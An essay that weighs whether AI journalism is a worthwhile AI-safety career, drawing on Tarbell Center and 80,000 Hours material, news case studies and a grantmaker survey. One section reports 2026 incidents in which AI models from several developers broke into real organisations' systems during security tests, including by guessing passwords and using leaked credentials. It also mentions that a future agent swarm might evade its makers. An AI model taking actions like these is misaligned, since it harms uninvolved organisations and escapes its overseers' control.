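# The argument that AI journalism is a valuable career path for AI safety

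## The argument, its authors and the job it recommends

AI journalism is independent reporting on artificial intelligence, the companies that build it and the governments that try to regulate it. The term does not cover newsrooms' own use of AI tools. Some people in the field of AI safety argue that becoming an AI journalist is among the most useful things a person can do with a career. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse it (to build a biological weapon, say) or lose control of it. Until now, newcomers to the field have mostly gone into technical research or policy.

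Much of the thinking behind the argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many funders of AI safety belong to the movement. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice with the same aim, has focused on advanced AI since 2025, and over a million people visit its website each year. It makes a guarded case for journalism. Staff at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism are more enthusiastic. Cillian Crosson founded the nonprofit in 2022 to train, place and fund reporters who cover AI. It also pays for residencies for senior writers and publishes a newsletter, Transformer.

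The Tarbell Center's main programme is a one-year fellowship, open to journalists who want to learn about AI and to subject experts who want to learn to report. According to the Center's *Fellowship* page, the next intake begins in June 2027 with a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, including guest lectures and graded assignments. Fellows meet in person for a week in August. From September to May, each fellow works as a reporter in a newsroom, and some stay for another year. Past hosts include TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

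The fellow's daily work there will be fairly ordinary reporting. 80,000 Hours' *Journalism* quotes at length a 2019 interview in which Kelsey Piper, then at the news site Vox, described the routine. Piper would send an editor about three story ideas, get one or two back, call experts, and try to file a draft before going home, while also revising the previous day's piece. Piper produced about four stories a week this way, and a fair number of others were dropped before they were finished.

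### The argument in steps

None of the people who make this argument sets it out as a chain of premises. Pieced together from what they have written, it runs as follows:

1. A few companies and governments are making decisions about AI that could have enormous consequences.
2. Those decisions depend partly on what the decision-makers know and partly on the pressure they feel from outside.
3. Good reporting supplies both the information and the pressure.
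4. Too few reporters understand AI well enough to do this.
5. A person with the right abilities can learn the job and fill part of the gap.

For such a person, the conclusion goes, AI journalism is among the best careers on offer.

In its mission statement, the Tarbell Center writes that the future of AI depends on decisions people are making now, and that making them well takes better information. This is close to the argument's first two steps. People can agree with it without expecting human extinction. The Center lists mass unemployment among the possible harms, alongside bioterrorism and loss of control, and a reader who worries only about jobs could accept the first step as it stands.

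The first step is broad enough to support a career in research or policy just as well as one in reporting. Only the later steps are specific to journalism, but even if there is a shortage of AI reporters and a given person is well suited to easing it, that person might do more good drafting regulations. The conclusion therefore requires a comparison between careers, which the Center's staff do offer, based partly on grantmakers' opinions.

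### Four routes from an article to a decision

*The Case for Journalism on AI* gives the fullest account of how reporting might influence decisions. Michel Justen, who had just joined the Tarbell Center, posted it in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 February 2025, under the name michel. The post describes four routes to that influence.

One thing AI journalists can do is scrutinise proposed rules. AI bills are long and technical, and flaws are easiest to fix before the vote. A reporter who publishes a loophole alerts the drafters and everyone who wants it closed. Justen cited the news site Euractiv's coverage of the European Union's AI Act as a past example, and saw the next opportunity in the bills that American states were then drafting.

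Reporters can also uncover risks or amplify warnings that specialists have already given. Justen says this provides "activation energy". Officials may be partly aware of a problem for years, and an article gives them a reason to deal with it now. The examples are a 404 Media investigation into sexual images on an AI platform and, as a future subject, governments' use of AI for surveillance.

Directing public attention may require no new facts. A clear explainer, or a news story that ties the day's events to a neglected subject, makes that subject more prominent for voters and elected officials. Justen cites Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay on the race to build "god-like AI" as an example. The last route, investigating companies and regulators, uncovers withheld facts, such as the restrictive non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI that Vox exposed. These investigations put pressure on their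 subjects through embarrassment and the prospect of more. Justen concedes that the effect of any single piece is hard to measure and that some of the evidence is anecdotal.

These routes require very different audiences. A story about a faulty clause can succeed with a few dozen readers if they include the official drafting it, whereas shifting public attention requires many readers. Piper told 80,000 Hours in 2019 that a median story drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers and a weak one perhaps 2,000, and that even 2,000 could be worth the effort if the right person was among them. So a reporter at a specialist publication may have a better chance of succeeding by some of these routes than one at a famous publication.

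In its 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center added two more specific claims, the first about voluntary safety commitments. AI companies have published policies on how they will test their most capable models and what they will do if the tests reveal a danger. Where no law makes a company keep such a promise, the main risk in breaking it is getting caught, and the Center wants reporters who can discover when that happens. The legal gap has since narrowed a little. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI safety advocacy*. That probably makes a reporter's job easier, because reporters can compare a company's conduct with its published protocols.

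The other claim is about warning shots, incidents that do limited damage but give early evidence of something much worse. The Center argues that a reporter with deep knowledge of AI can recognise one and convey the right degree of urgency. This is harder than it sounds, because the reporter must also know when an alarming incident means little. A plausible candidate is from 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, went through the details and concluded that a future swarm might evade its makers altogether. This is the kind of analysis the Center has in mind, though Wiblin works for a charity with a declared view on AI risk, not a newsroom.

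### Why newspapers and not podcasts

The Tarbell Center deliberately prefers newsrooms, especially old and prestigious ones that publish mainly text. Sawyer Bernath (2025), the Center's operations director, defends this preference in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, posted on the same forum that October. Bernath admits that it looks backwards to many people, since audiences have moved to video and podcasts.

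The argument starts from how people learn that something has happened. They may see it themselves or hear about it from a friend who did, but most events don't reach them this way. They may read a press release, whose writers have their own interests. Or they may rely on a professional reporter who has checked what happened. Bernath claims that this checking establishes shared facts that all other communication relies on. A podcaster and an angry relative can disagree about what an earthquake means for the government, but both accept that the earthquake happened, because a newspaper reported it. Even people who despise the press mostly behave this way. On this view, a person who improves the reporting also indirectly improves the talk that depends on it. Bernath also thinks somebody should make videos.

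Bernath is careful to apply the claim mainly to isolated events, and much less to analysis, opinion pieces, framing or an editor's choice of what to cover. A reporter can establish whether a company broke a promise or whether a model got out of its test environment. But many of the disputes that matter most in AI safety are about forecasts and interpretation, such as how fast the systems will improve and whether a failure in a laboratory test predicts anything outside it. Fact-checking settles few of those. The shared-facts argument therefore gives strong support to investigations and incident reporting but rather weak support to explanatory work, which Justen expects to generate much of the public's attention.

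It is also an argument for careful reporting in any outlet. Established newspapers have fact-checkers and a reputation to lose, but a newsletter can have both. The Center publishes a newsletter itself, so it evidently agrees to some extent.

### The guarded version

Cody Fenwick drew on experience in the news industry to write the journalism review for 80,000 Hours in September 2022, and updated it in April 2023. Its verdict is still "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", which the charity says means journalism will be the best option for some people, if they are especially well suited to it. People who suit it write fast, tolerate long hours and an uncertain job market, and can make important material interesting to readers who did not seek it out.

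The review is about journalism in general and lists AI as one of several subjects that deserve more coverage, along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the decline of liberal democracy. Fenwick would especially like readers to become credible science and technology reporters, but adds that people with technical skills relevant to pressing problems probably have better options elsewhere.

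Fenwick also thinks much less of what newsrooms produce than the Tarbell staff do. A lot of it is duplicative, and outlets race to break stories, such as a candidate's choice of running mate, that readers would have learned a day or two later at no loss. Advertising and subscriptions reward whatever holds attention. Junior reporters often write what an editor assigns, under a headline somebody else chose. Some coverage does harm. As one example, Fenwick says some people fear that stories about how impressive AI systems are could encourage an arms race to build them.

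This changes the fifth step but doesn't refute any of the five. The person who fills the gap gets a job in an industry with its own priorities, and may spend years on other people's stories before having much say in what they cover. Fenwick notes that a philanthropically funded outlet can loosen that constraint.

80,000 Hours has since warmed somewhat to AI reporting. Its job board lists openings at the Tarbell Center, and it has added interviews to the review's reading list, including Qureshi (2026), *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. Late in 2026 Wiblin went further in a piece for 80,000 Hours on making trouble for the leading AI companies, calling the work of holding them to account an underrated career path. Wiblin credits journalists, campaigners and staff who object from the inside with a record that is "impressive for how little effort has gone into it", and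 wants more investigators to uncover company misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours has given AI safety advocacy a full review, with the same rating as journalism, but it still has no full review of AI reporting.

### Journalism and advocacy

Wiblin lists reporters and campaigners together, but the Tarbell staff carefully distinguish between them. Advocacy is communication meant to win support for a conclusion or policy already chosen. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good advocates are "laser focused" on the action they want particular people to take. Justen describes journalism as starting from questions, and advises anyone who mainly wants to broadcast conclusions to do something else. For example, a finding that an AI safety bill would do nothing makes a good story for a reporter but is a problem for the bill's campaigners.

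Bernath gives three reasons why the Center does not act as an advocacy group. Its staff are probably wrong about some things and will not find out by supporting only people who agree with them. Editors want ordinary AI stories far more than stories about extinction. And if the Center placed believers in every newsroom to write about superintelligence, critics would accuse it of manipulating the press, "and they'd be right".

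80,000 Hours distinguishes journalism from advocacy less clearly. The charity reviews the two careers separately and treats journalism as useful experience for a future advocate. Yet Fenwick lists supporting movements that are trying to do good as one way for journalists to do good, and is particularly excited about coverage that informs people about effective altruism. Fenwick also suggests choosing stories by how important, solvable and neglected the underlying problem is, and points out that the angle of a story can matter as much as its topic. Two articles with identical facts can leave opposite impressions, so accuracy alone does not separate journalism from advocacy. A reporter also has to be willing to publish stories that count against the view they favour.

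Justen's post listed, among the failings of current coverage, outlets that treat talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. A commenter objected that doubt about rapid progress is a legitimate position, that the articles Justen had linked to gave evidence for it, and that support for AI journalism should not depend on whether a reporter expects rapid progress. Justen agreed that the objection was fair and that the post had overstated the point, but maintained that most articles either accept the companies' claims uncritically or dismiss them entirely. Another reader thought the problem was that the coverage lacked reasons, and said that a well-argued piece calling AI "fancy autocomplete" could be excellent, as could one predicting an explosion in its abilities by 2027.

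That is a better standard than the one Justen began with, and it changes the fourth step to mean a shortage of reporters who examine the evidence, whatever they conclude. The Tarbell Center did not fully adopt it. In its appeal of September 2025, seven months later, the Center still named journalists' scepticism about transformative AI as a reason newsrooms would fail to cover the subject properly, and it attributed that scepticism largely to a lack of engagement with the research. That no doubt describes many reporters. The appeal leaves open how the Center would regard a reporter who has read the research and is still sceptical, although Bernath wrote the following month that the Center often funds reporting its own staff disagree with.

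## Does reporting change what AI companies and governments do?

Supporters of AI journalism mostly cite examples in which a company or government acted soon after a related article appeared, and they credit the article. Whether it deserves the credit depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This is fairly easy to estimate for a leaked contract and very hard for a national policy. The examples also come from people looking for successes, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary story has any effect.

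### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best example is from Vox. In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

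OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded a day later in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". He also said he had not known about the clause and that the company was changing its exit documents. The following Wednesday, Vox obtained leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, suggested Altman did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. OpenAI then began contacting former employees to release them from the ban on criticism.

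Other outlets credit Vox. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* says Vox was the first to report the terms, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that OpenAI promised to remove some of the language after Vox's report. Without the report, OpenAI might still have quietly amended the agreement for people who left later. It seems much less likely to have released people who had already signed, since the agreement stopped those who knew about it from complaining in public.

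The reporting changed a contract and made it safer for some people to talk, but it did not obviously change how OpenAI builds or tests its models. A group of whistleblowers spoke out the next month, and Platformer warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. The one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and an organiser of the group, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the remaining agreements might explain why the allegations were so thin.

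This is still close to ideal evidence about journalism as a career, because a staff reporter had sources who were willing to take a legal risk and an editor who ran a second story within days. But such stories are rare. If Piper kept up anything like the four stories a week described in 2019, this one came after many hundreds of others.

### The Hogarth essay and the British taskforce

According to Justen's post, Ian Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times reportedly played an important part in creating the political will for Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. Longreads (2023) summarised the essay, published in mid-April 2023, as a call to slow the global race towards artificial general intelligence, put more money into safety research and accept some government oversight.

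The dates weaken this claim. The government had already announced the taskforce in an update to its security and foreign policy, which RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March. Pressure to act began even earlier. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) refers to a December 2022 memo in which the council, a group of expert advisers, urged ministers to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A former Downing Street adviser from Dominic Cummings's time there also wrote in The Spectator that conversations with AI researchers had alarmed the adviser's team.

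The taskforce's purpose did change after the essay. On 24 April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the taskforce mainly as a way to build British capability, spread the technology through public services and raise productivity. It also mentioned safety, largely as a condition for public trust. By 18 June, Hogarth was in charge and safety research was a key focus for the coming months, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

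The essay may not have caused that shift, because much else happened that spring. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, treats ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as the event that galvanised concern. The following May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. Sunak could question the companies' leaders directly, so he did not depend on a newspaper for the warning.

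The essay may still have helped Hogarth get the job. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) calls it viral and says he was appointed two months later. The official announcement cites his business record and annual report on the state of AI, but doesn't mention the essay. The essay probably had some influence on who ran the taskforce and what it worked on, but almost none on whether Britain had one.

The institute that came out of it had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three leading models before the public could use them. TIME judged then that the institute had yet to prove its tests made AI systems safer.

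Hogarth's essay was influential because an insider wrote it, so this case is weak evidence about the value of becoming a reporter. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, and told TIME that spending time with the people building them revealed things "that just weren’t really visible in any public setting". The case does suggest that an editor who persuades insiders to write can have a lot of influence, but those jobs are senior and there are few of them.

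### A cloud contract and a European law

Justen's other two examples are harder to judge. 404 Media investigated an AI platform backed by the venture capital firm a16z that had generated images which "could be categorized as child pornography". Justen says the report led a cloud computing provider to drop the platform and contributed to wider industry action against such images. The report could plausibly have caused the provider's decision, because a company with a reputation to protect can end a contract quickly without a new law. How much that helped depends on whether the platform could easily find another provider. The claim about the wider industry is much weaker, since sexual images of children are among the least neglected AI harms and companies also had legal reasons to act.

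Justen makes an even weaker claim about the news site Euractiv, that its detailed coverage of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act "may have played a key role" in keeping general-purpose models covered by the law. This is plausible, because most people with a stake in a negotiation are not in the room and learn about drafts from the specialist press. But ChatGPT came out partway through the process and gave every negotiator a reason to think about general-purpose models. Justen names no official who says that Euractiv's articles changed their mind.

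Such testimony sometimes exists. 80,000 Hours describes a March 2020 opinion piece by the academic Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks against COVID-19 while public health experts advised the opposite. Michael Basso, a scientist at the American health agency that later reversed its advice, had been pushing for masks internally and called Tufekci's criticism the "tipping point". 80,000 Hours still wonders whether the agency would have changed course a few weeks later anyway. Tufekci, like Hogarth, was an outside expert writing an opinion piece.

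### Who disclosed the break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from four companies got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The cases are similar but became public in different ways, so they are a cleaner test of whether reporting changes what companies and governments do.

| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported a breach; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused it |
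| Anthropic | Its models hacked three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in late July |
| Meta | Its model breached an unnamed company | The Information reported it; Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Its model entered three companies' systems in May | The Wall Street Journal reported it; Google confirmed it on 18 September |

*OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI then came forward, so reporters uncovered neither the breach nor who was responsible. Lawyers had more to do with what followed than reporters did. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and OpenAI promised a technical report. That report, released in August, showed that the company had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Reporting such as *OpenAI had warnings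 before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) made the findings easier to understand after OpenAI had published them itself.

Meta's case is different. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN wire story, reports Meta's confirmation and credits The Information with the discovery. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), does much the same. The Information's sources also said that the model had altered the other company's internal systems, which Meta's statement did not mention. Meta might soon have disclosed the incident itself, as Anthropic had just done. The difference between the outlet with sources and the outlets that passed its story on matters to someone choosing a career. Millions more people may have heard the news from CNN, but without CNN they would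 have heard it from another outlet.

Google is the strongest example of the four. Its Gemini model was doing an exercise involving a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. The model had internet access, which nobody had intended. It guessed passwords until it got into the real firm's system, and in two other cases it used login details found in a public repository. Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, says it told the relevant developers in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) points out that Google then said nothing in public for about seven weeks, until the Journal had the story.

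The reporting probably did not make the tests any safer. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had fixed all known problems weeks earlier, and Google says it had contacted the organisations affected. Outsiders did learn that the problem was industry-wide and that a leading developer would not make such an incident public when nothing forced it to, which is useful to anyone deciding whether disclosure should be voluntary. Still, this particular Journal story may not have been necessary. After three similar disclosures, every technology reporter had reason to ask Google whether it had had such an incident, and another outlet may well have got the answer by the end of the year.

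### Evidence beyond single cases

80,000 Hours says it struggled to find systematic studies of journalism's effects, and asks readers to send in any they know of. Two such studies are relevant, although neither is about AI.

In a randomised experiment published in Science in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited dozens of mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of these outlets published stories on chosen policy subjects in weeks that the researchers picked at random. People discussed those subjects on Twitter considerably more in the weeks with the stories, and because the timing was random, other events could not explain the increase. This supports the claim that news coverage can direct public attention, even when the outlets are mostly small. The experiment does not show that anyone changed a law or a company's conduct afterwards. It also tested several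 outlets publishing together, so it does not measure the effect of one more reporter.

Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) found that after local newspapers closed, the local facilities of publicly listed companies broke more rules and incurred larger penalties, which suggests that the papers had been restraining them. This is closer to the accountability that the Tarbell Center hopes for. The finding applies only partly to AI, because the study counted breaches of rules that regulators already enforced, and AI developers face few such rules. A closure can also leave a town with hardly any reporters, whereas the national press already covers the large AI companies heavily. Adding one more reporter to that coverage surely deters less misconduct than having one reporter where there were none, unless the new reporter can understand technical safety reports that the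 others can't.

Both studies fit the older cases that 80,000 Hours collects, in which persistent reporting had the clearest effects. Sarah Kliff and several newsrooms published patients' surprise medical bills for years before Congress restricted surprise billing. Other successes changed less than they seemed to. Reporting on Scott Pruitt's use of public money drove him out of the Environmental Protection Agency, but his replacement had similar views.

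### How coverage can do harm

Reporting can also change decisions for the worse. The standard example is the 2002 New York Times report that Saddam Hussein was seeking parts for an atomic bomb. It relied heavily on anonymous officials, its claims turned out to be dubious, and it helped supporters of the Iraq war make their case. AI reporters depend on anonymous insiders too, many of whom have shares in a company or a grudge against one. 80,000 Hours warns that a story can also provoke more backlash than support, or push officials to overcorrect and create a new problem.

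Some evidence also supports the worry Fenwick mentions, that coverage could encourage an AI arms race. Ritchie and colleagues write that DeepMind's AlphaGo program helped drive Chinese investment in advanced AI when it beat the world champion at the board game Go. DeepMind staged the match as a publicity event, and reporters could hardly have ignored it, but it shows how a government may respond when it learns that AI has become powerful. Britain's first response to ChatGPT was similar. The AI Council asked for national capability in its memo, and the government promised in its April 2023 announcement to make the country "globally competitive".

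This doesn't make silence the better policy, since governments would have noticed ChatGPT without the press. But it does mean that articles about impressive new abilities, the easiest AI stories to sell to an editor, are probably the least useful kind for safety and may be harmful. Investigations carry less of this risk, but companies have little reason to admit problems if the coverage is equally bad when they stay silent. Anthropic came forward and got headlines about its models hacking three organisations, while Google stayed silent and got much the same headlines seven weeks later. It therefore matters that reporters treat concealment as the worse offence.

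### From concern to law

One of Justen's main arguments for AI journalism in early 2025 was that the public did not know how fast AI was developing. Justen also suggested reporting on the gap between the AI regulation American voters wanted and the rules they had. By late 2026, this gap looks like the more important subject, at least where politicians are concerned. TechSpot reports that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

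An announced bill may not become law. California and New York have laws on safety protocols and incident reports, but the federal government responded to the summer's break-ins with a voluntary testing framework. Reuters reported that officials told developers it would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Britain, Labour came to power in 2024 promising to regulate the most advanced AI, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not done so a year later. ControlAI, a campaign group, says in The Spectator Australia that more than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed its statement on the risk of extinction, and that Downing Street lags behind them. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that existing controls are "largely in the hands of the firms that are developing the technology".

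Warnings have therefore reached many legislators without producing much binding law. Better reporting won't change some of the reasons for this, such as competition with China and the money that AI brings in, but it might change others. For example, few voters know which companies lobbied against which clause, or what a voluntary framework lets a developer leave out. Reporters need documents, sources and the patience to read a bill to find this out, and the work takes longer than writing another explainer on why AI could be dangerous.

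## Is another AI reporter worth more than another researcher or policy specialist?

Someone with the patience to read a bill closely and the tact to win over sources could also draft bills or join a research group, and sceptics of the journalism argument think that would usually be the better choice. A researcher who finds a reliable way to catch a model deceiving its testers has made something developers can use, and a policy specialist can write the rule that requires them to use it. A reporter depends on the right people reading the story, caring about it, and responding sensibly.

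AI news is not in short supply either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the Tarbell Center for donors in November 2025 and was unsure that the field needed more investment or that people trying to enter it needed fellowships. There was more technology reporting every day, and he had no trouble finding material. His scepticism was mild, since the same review said that better journalism was needed and that the Center could reasonably have "a bunch more funding".

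80,000 Hours similarly advises that people with relevant technical skills probably have better options outside journalism, but this applies only to them. A good writer who would make a mediocre engineer gives up little research by becoming a journalist, and their realistic alternative is more likely to be policy work.

### How many AI reporters there are

Supporters reply that AI journalism is neglected, meaning that it gets little effort for its importance, so a new reporter can take on valuable work that nobody has started. Justen's *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites an estimate by Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, that in early 2025 only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting Tarbell fellows. Far more people work on AI safety. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026)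 extrapolated from older counts to about 1,400 full-time workers, and a grantmaker who replied thought even that was too low.

Hashim's figure depends heavily on who counts as covering AI. In a January interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, *38.4* (2025), Hashim said that the New York Times had plenty of work for its many technology reporters but not enough to keep several agriculture reporters busy. Many of those technology reporters must have written about AI companies at least some of the time.

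The figure is also old. No one seems to have published a newer count, but the number must now be well above 20. NPR has a team covering AI (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026, *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting*). In August 2026 TIME announced two new senior correspondents and a plan to publish its AI newsletter five days a week. Business Insider hired two reporters for AI and emerging technology in March (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider hires two reporters to cover AI, emerging tech*). The Information gave Cory Weinberg a beat covering only Anthropic (Talking Biz News, *A tech columnist departure noted by AI*). The Tarbell Center's 16 fellows of 2025 and the 20 it planned for 2026 would together outnumber the full-time reporters Hashim counted.

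Some of this hiring only moves reporters around. TIME's recruits came from the Washington Post and the Guardian, and Editor & Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team* shows that the Times soon took Weinberg from The Information. Each move leaves a vacancy that the old employer may not fill. A famous outlet's latest hire therefore may not increase the total number of AI reporters, but a newcomer who fills one of these vacancies does.

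The number of reporters is a poor measure of how neglected AI journalism is, because reporters duplicate each other's work much more than researchers do. The fortieth article about a new model adds almost nothing to the first 39. The Tarbell Center argued in its 2025 appeal that even a technology desk that takes AI seriously will prioritize model releases and funding deals over technical research findings or policy in China. This is a good answer to Mowshowitz, because coverage can be plentiful overall while hardly anyone follows a particular subject. A new reporter is worth a lot only if an editor will let them cover such a subject.

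### What an AI journalist is worth to people who fund the field

Justen also claimed that grantmakers value the marginal AI journalist more than the marginal policy or technical alignment researcher. Marginal value is the good done by one more person, which is what someone choosing a career needs to know. The claim appears to come from *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which the blogger Scott Alexander posted in 2024. The survey produced the same ranking, but it did not measure marginal value, and respondents did not have to be grantmakers.

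Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare the worth of various things the field might want. Alexander disqualified 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension question, leaving 50. Because a dollar means different things to people who manage different sums, Alexander's unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains newcomers. A respondent might say that creating one AI journalist was worth creating two such researchers.

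The actual medians were closer. A commenter calculated from them that a typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 typical technical researchers and 1.7 typical policy people. Respondents also estimated the value of $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, and the median answer implied that one researcher was worth $125,000, which makes the journalist worth $150,000 and the policy person a little under $90,000. Alexander warned that the dollar figure came from a wide range of estimates and rounded it down to $100,000. The figure also measures worth rather than cost. Another commenter said $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort.

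Alexander told respondents to value the researcher "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the last one to get a place. Averages like this can't settle a career choice, which depends on what one more person would add. Suppose ten reporters together do work worth 100. The average is 10, but an eleventh might add 9 if important subjects are still uncovered, or 1 if the first ten already cover them all. One commenter wondered whether journalists were still rare enough for the next one to be worth nearly as much as the others. If so, the survey understates the case for journalism, but this is the neglectedness argument again, which the survey doesn't test.

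The comparison with policy is especially weak. Going by respondents' median answers, shifting American AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes was worth about as much as 13 technical academics, or $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. A commenter who admitted to some bias found this implausible and thought respondents were "massively overrating the importance of the alignment community relative to the US government". In reply, someone mostly agreed but pointed out that influential think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million, so $8 million might really buy an improvement of that size. If respondents undervalued government policy, they probably also undervalued the people who work on it, and undervaluing them by a factor of 1.7 would be enough to make the policy person worth as much as the journalist. Another commenter thought the typical policy person in the questions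 was badly underqualified compared with the typical researcher, and said that someone who knew how government works would be worth more than ten of those policy people.

By the same medians, an extraordinary policy person is worth more than 20 typical ones, or about a dozen typical journalists. Differences between people in one career are therefore much larger than the difference between the careers. On this reading, the survey supports choosing the work one would be unusually good at more than it supports choosing journalism.

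### The odds of getting in

Respondents were estimating the value of people who had already become AI journalists, and most applicants never do. Bernath wrote in October 2025 that the fellowship's staff would have more than 2,000 applications to vet. The programme planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, up from seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025, which meant about one place for every hundred applications. A serious candidate's odds are better, because many of the applications are surely careless, but still poor.

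The Tarbell Center accepted applications for its 2027–28 fellowship until 22 November 2026. Candidates then face a work test and interviews with the Center and newsrooms before the final selection in late March. Fellows will earn $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience, will earn $115,000 to $135,000. The partner newsrooms are in Hong Kong, London and five American cities, and the Center can rarely sponsor visas.

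The stipend was $50,000 in early 2025, which is good money for a beginner. The median American journalist earned $48,370 in 2021, according to official figures cited by 80,000 Hours, so a fellow may well take a pay cut to stay in the profession afterwards. In September 2025 the Center said that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. It had made only 25 early-career placements by then, so this is about ten people at most. The others were freelancing, had another year at their host newsroom funded by the Center, or had left journalism for work the Center considers useful.

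The wider job market for journalists is poor. America had about 47,100 journalism jobs in 2021, and official forecasters expected 9% fewer by 2031, though some 4,900 would still open each year as people left. Growth is concentrated at the top outlets. The blog Media Confidential (2026) reports that the New York Times newsroom has doubled in a decade to 2,300 journalists. *6 pr people for every journalist*, a tally by the public relations site Everything-PR, reports that the Minneapolis Star Tribune lost 15 journalists and the Chicago television station WGN cut nine reporters and anchors. AI is one of the few subjects that newsrooms want to cover more, but their recent hires are mostly experienced.

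There are other ways into AI journalism. The Tarbell Center's new grants to newsrooms can pay for whole reporting teams (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Nine journalists will each get up to $25,000 to spend ten months investigating AI, according to the Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. But these nine are already journalists, so the fellowship helps reporters move into covering AI more than it helps outsiders become reporters.

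Some evidence suggests that the fellows are good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell journalists who had contacted him had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. But he was giving an impression rather than a count of errors, and he is a source for these reporters and was recommending a $10,000 donation to the Center at the time. He was also comparing them with other working journalists, whereas an applicant needs to know how much better they would do than the next person on the Center's list, who would get the same training.

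### Other jobs that are short of people

Applicants for other AI safety jobs also have a low chance of being hired. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* assumes a hiring manager who has 500 applications and moves on from any that doesn't stand out immediately. Yet many people who hire for these jobs say they can't find enough candidates, and they tend to think candidates for their own kind of job are the scarcest.

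Muehlhauser makes this case for grantmakers, the people who decide which projects a funder supports. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser says that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the post often stays empty and the money goes unspent for another year. This claim is much stronger than Justen's because it covers what happens without the extra person. But Muehlhauser was recruiting at the time, and some readers were sceptical. One asked why money was waiting when several established groups, including the Tarbell Center, could each absorb another $10 million. Another put the number of AI safety grantmakers at about 50, or one for every 28 workers, which didn't look like a shortage. Muehlhauser answered that staff now spend much of their time designing new organisations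 and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than approving a renewal.

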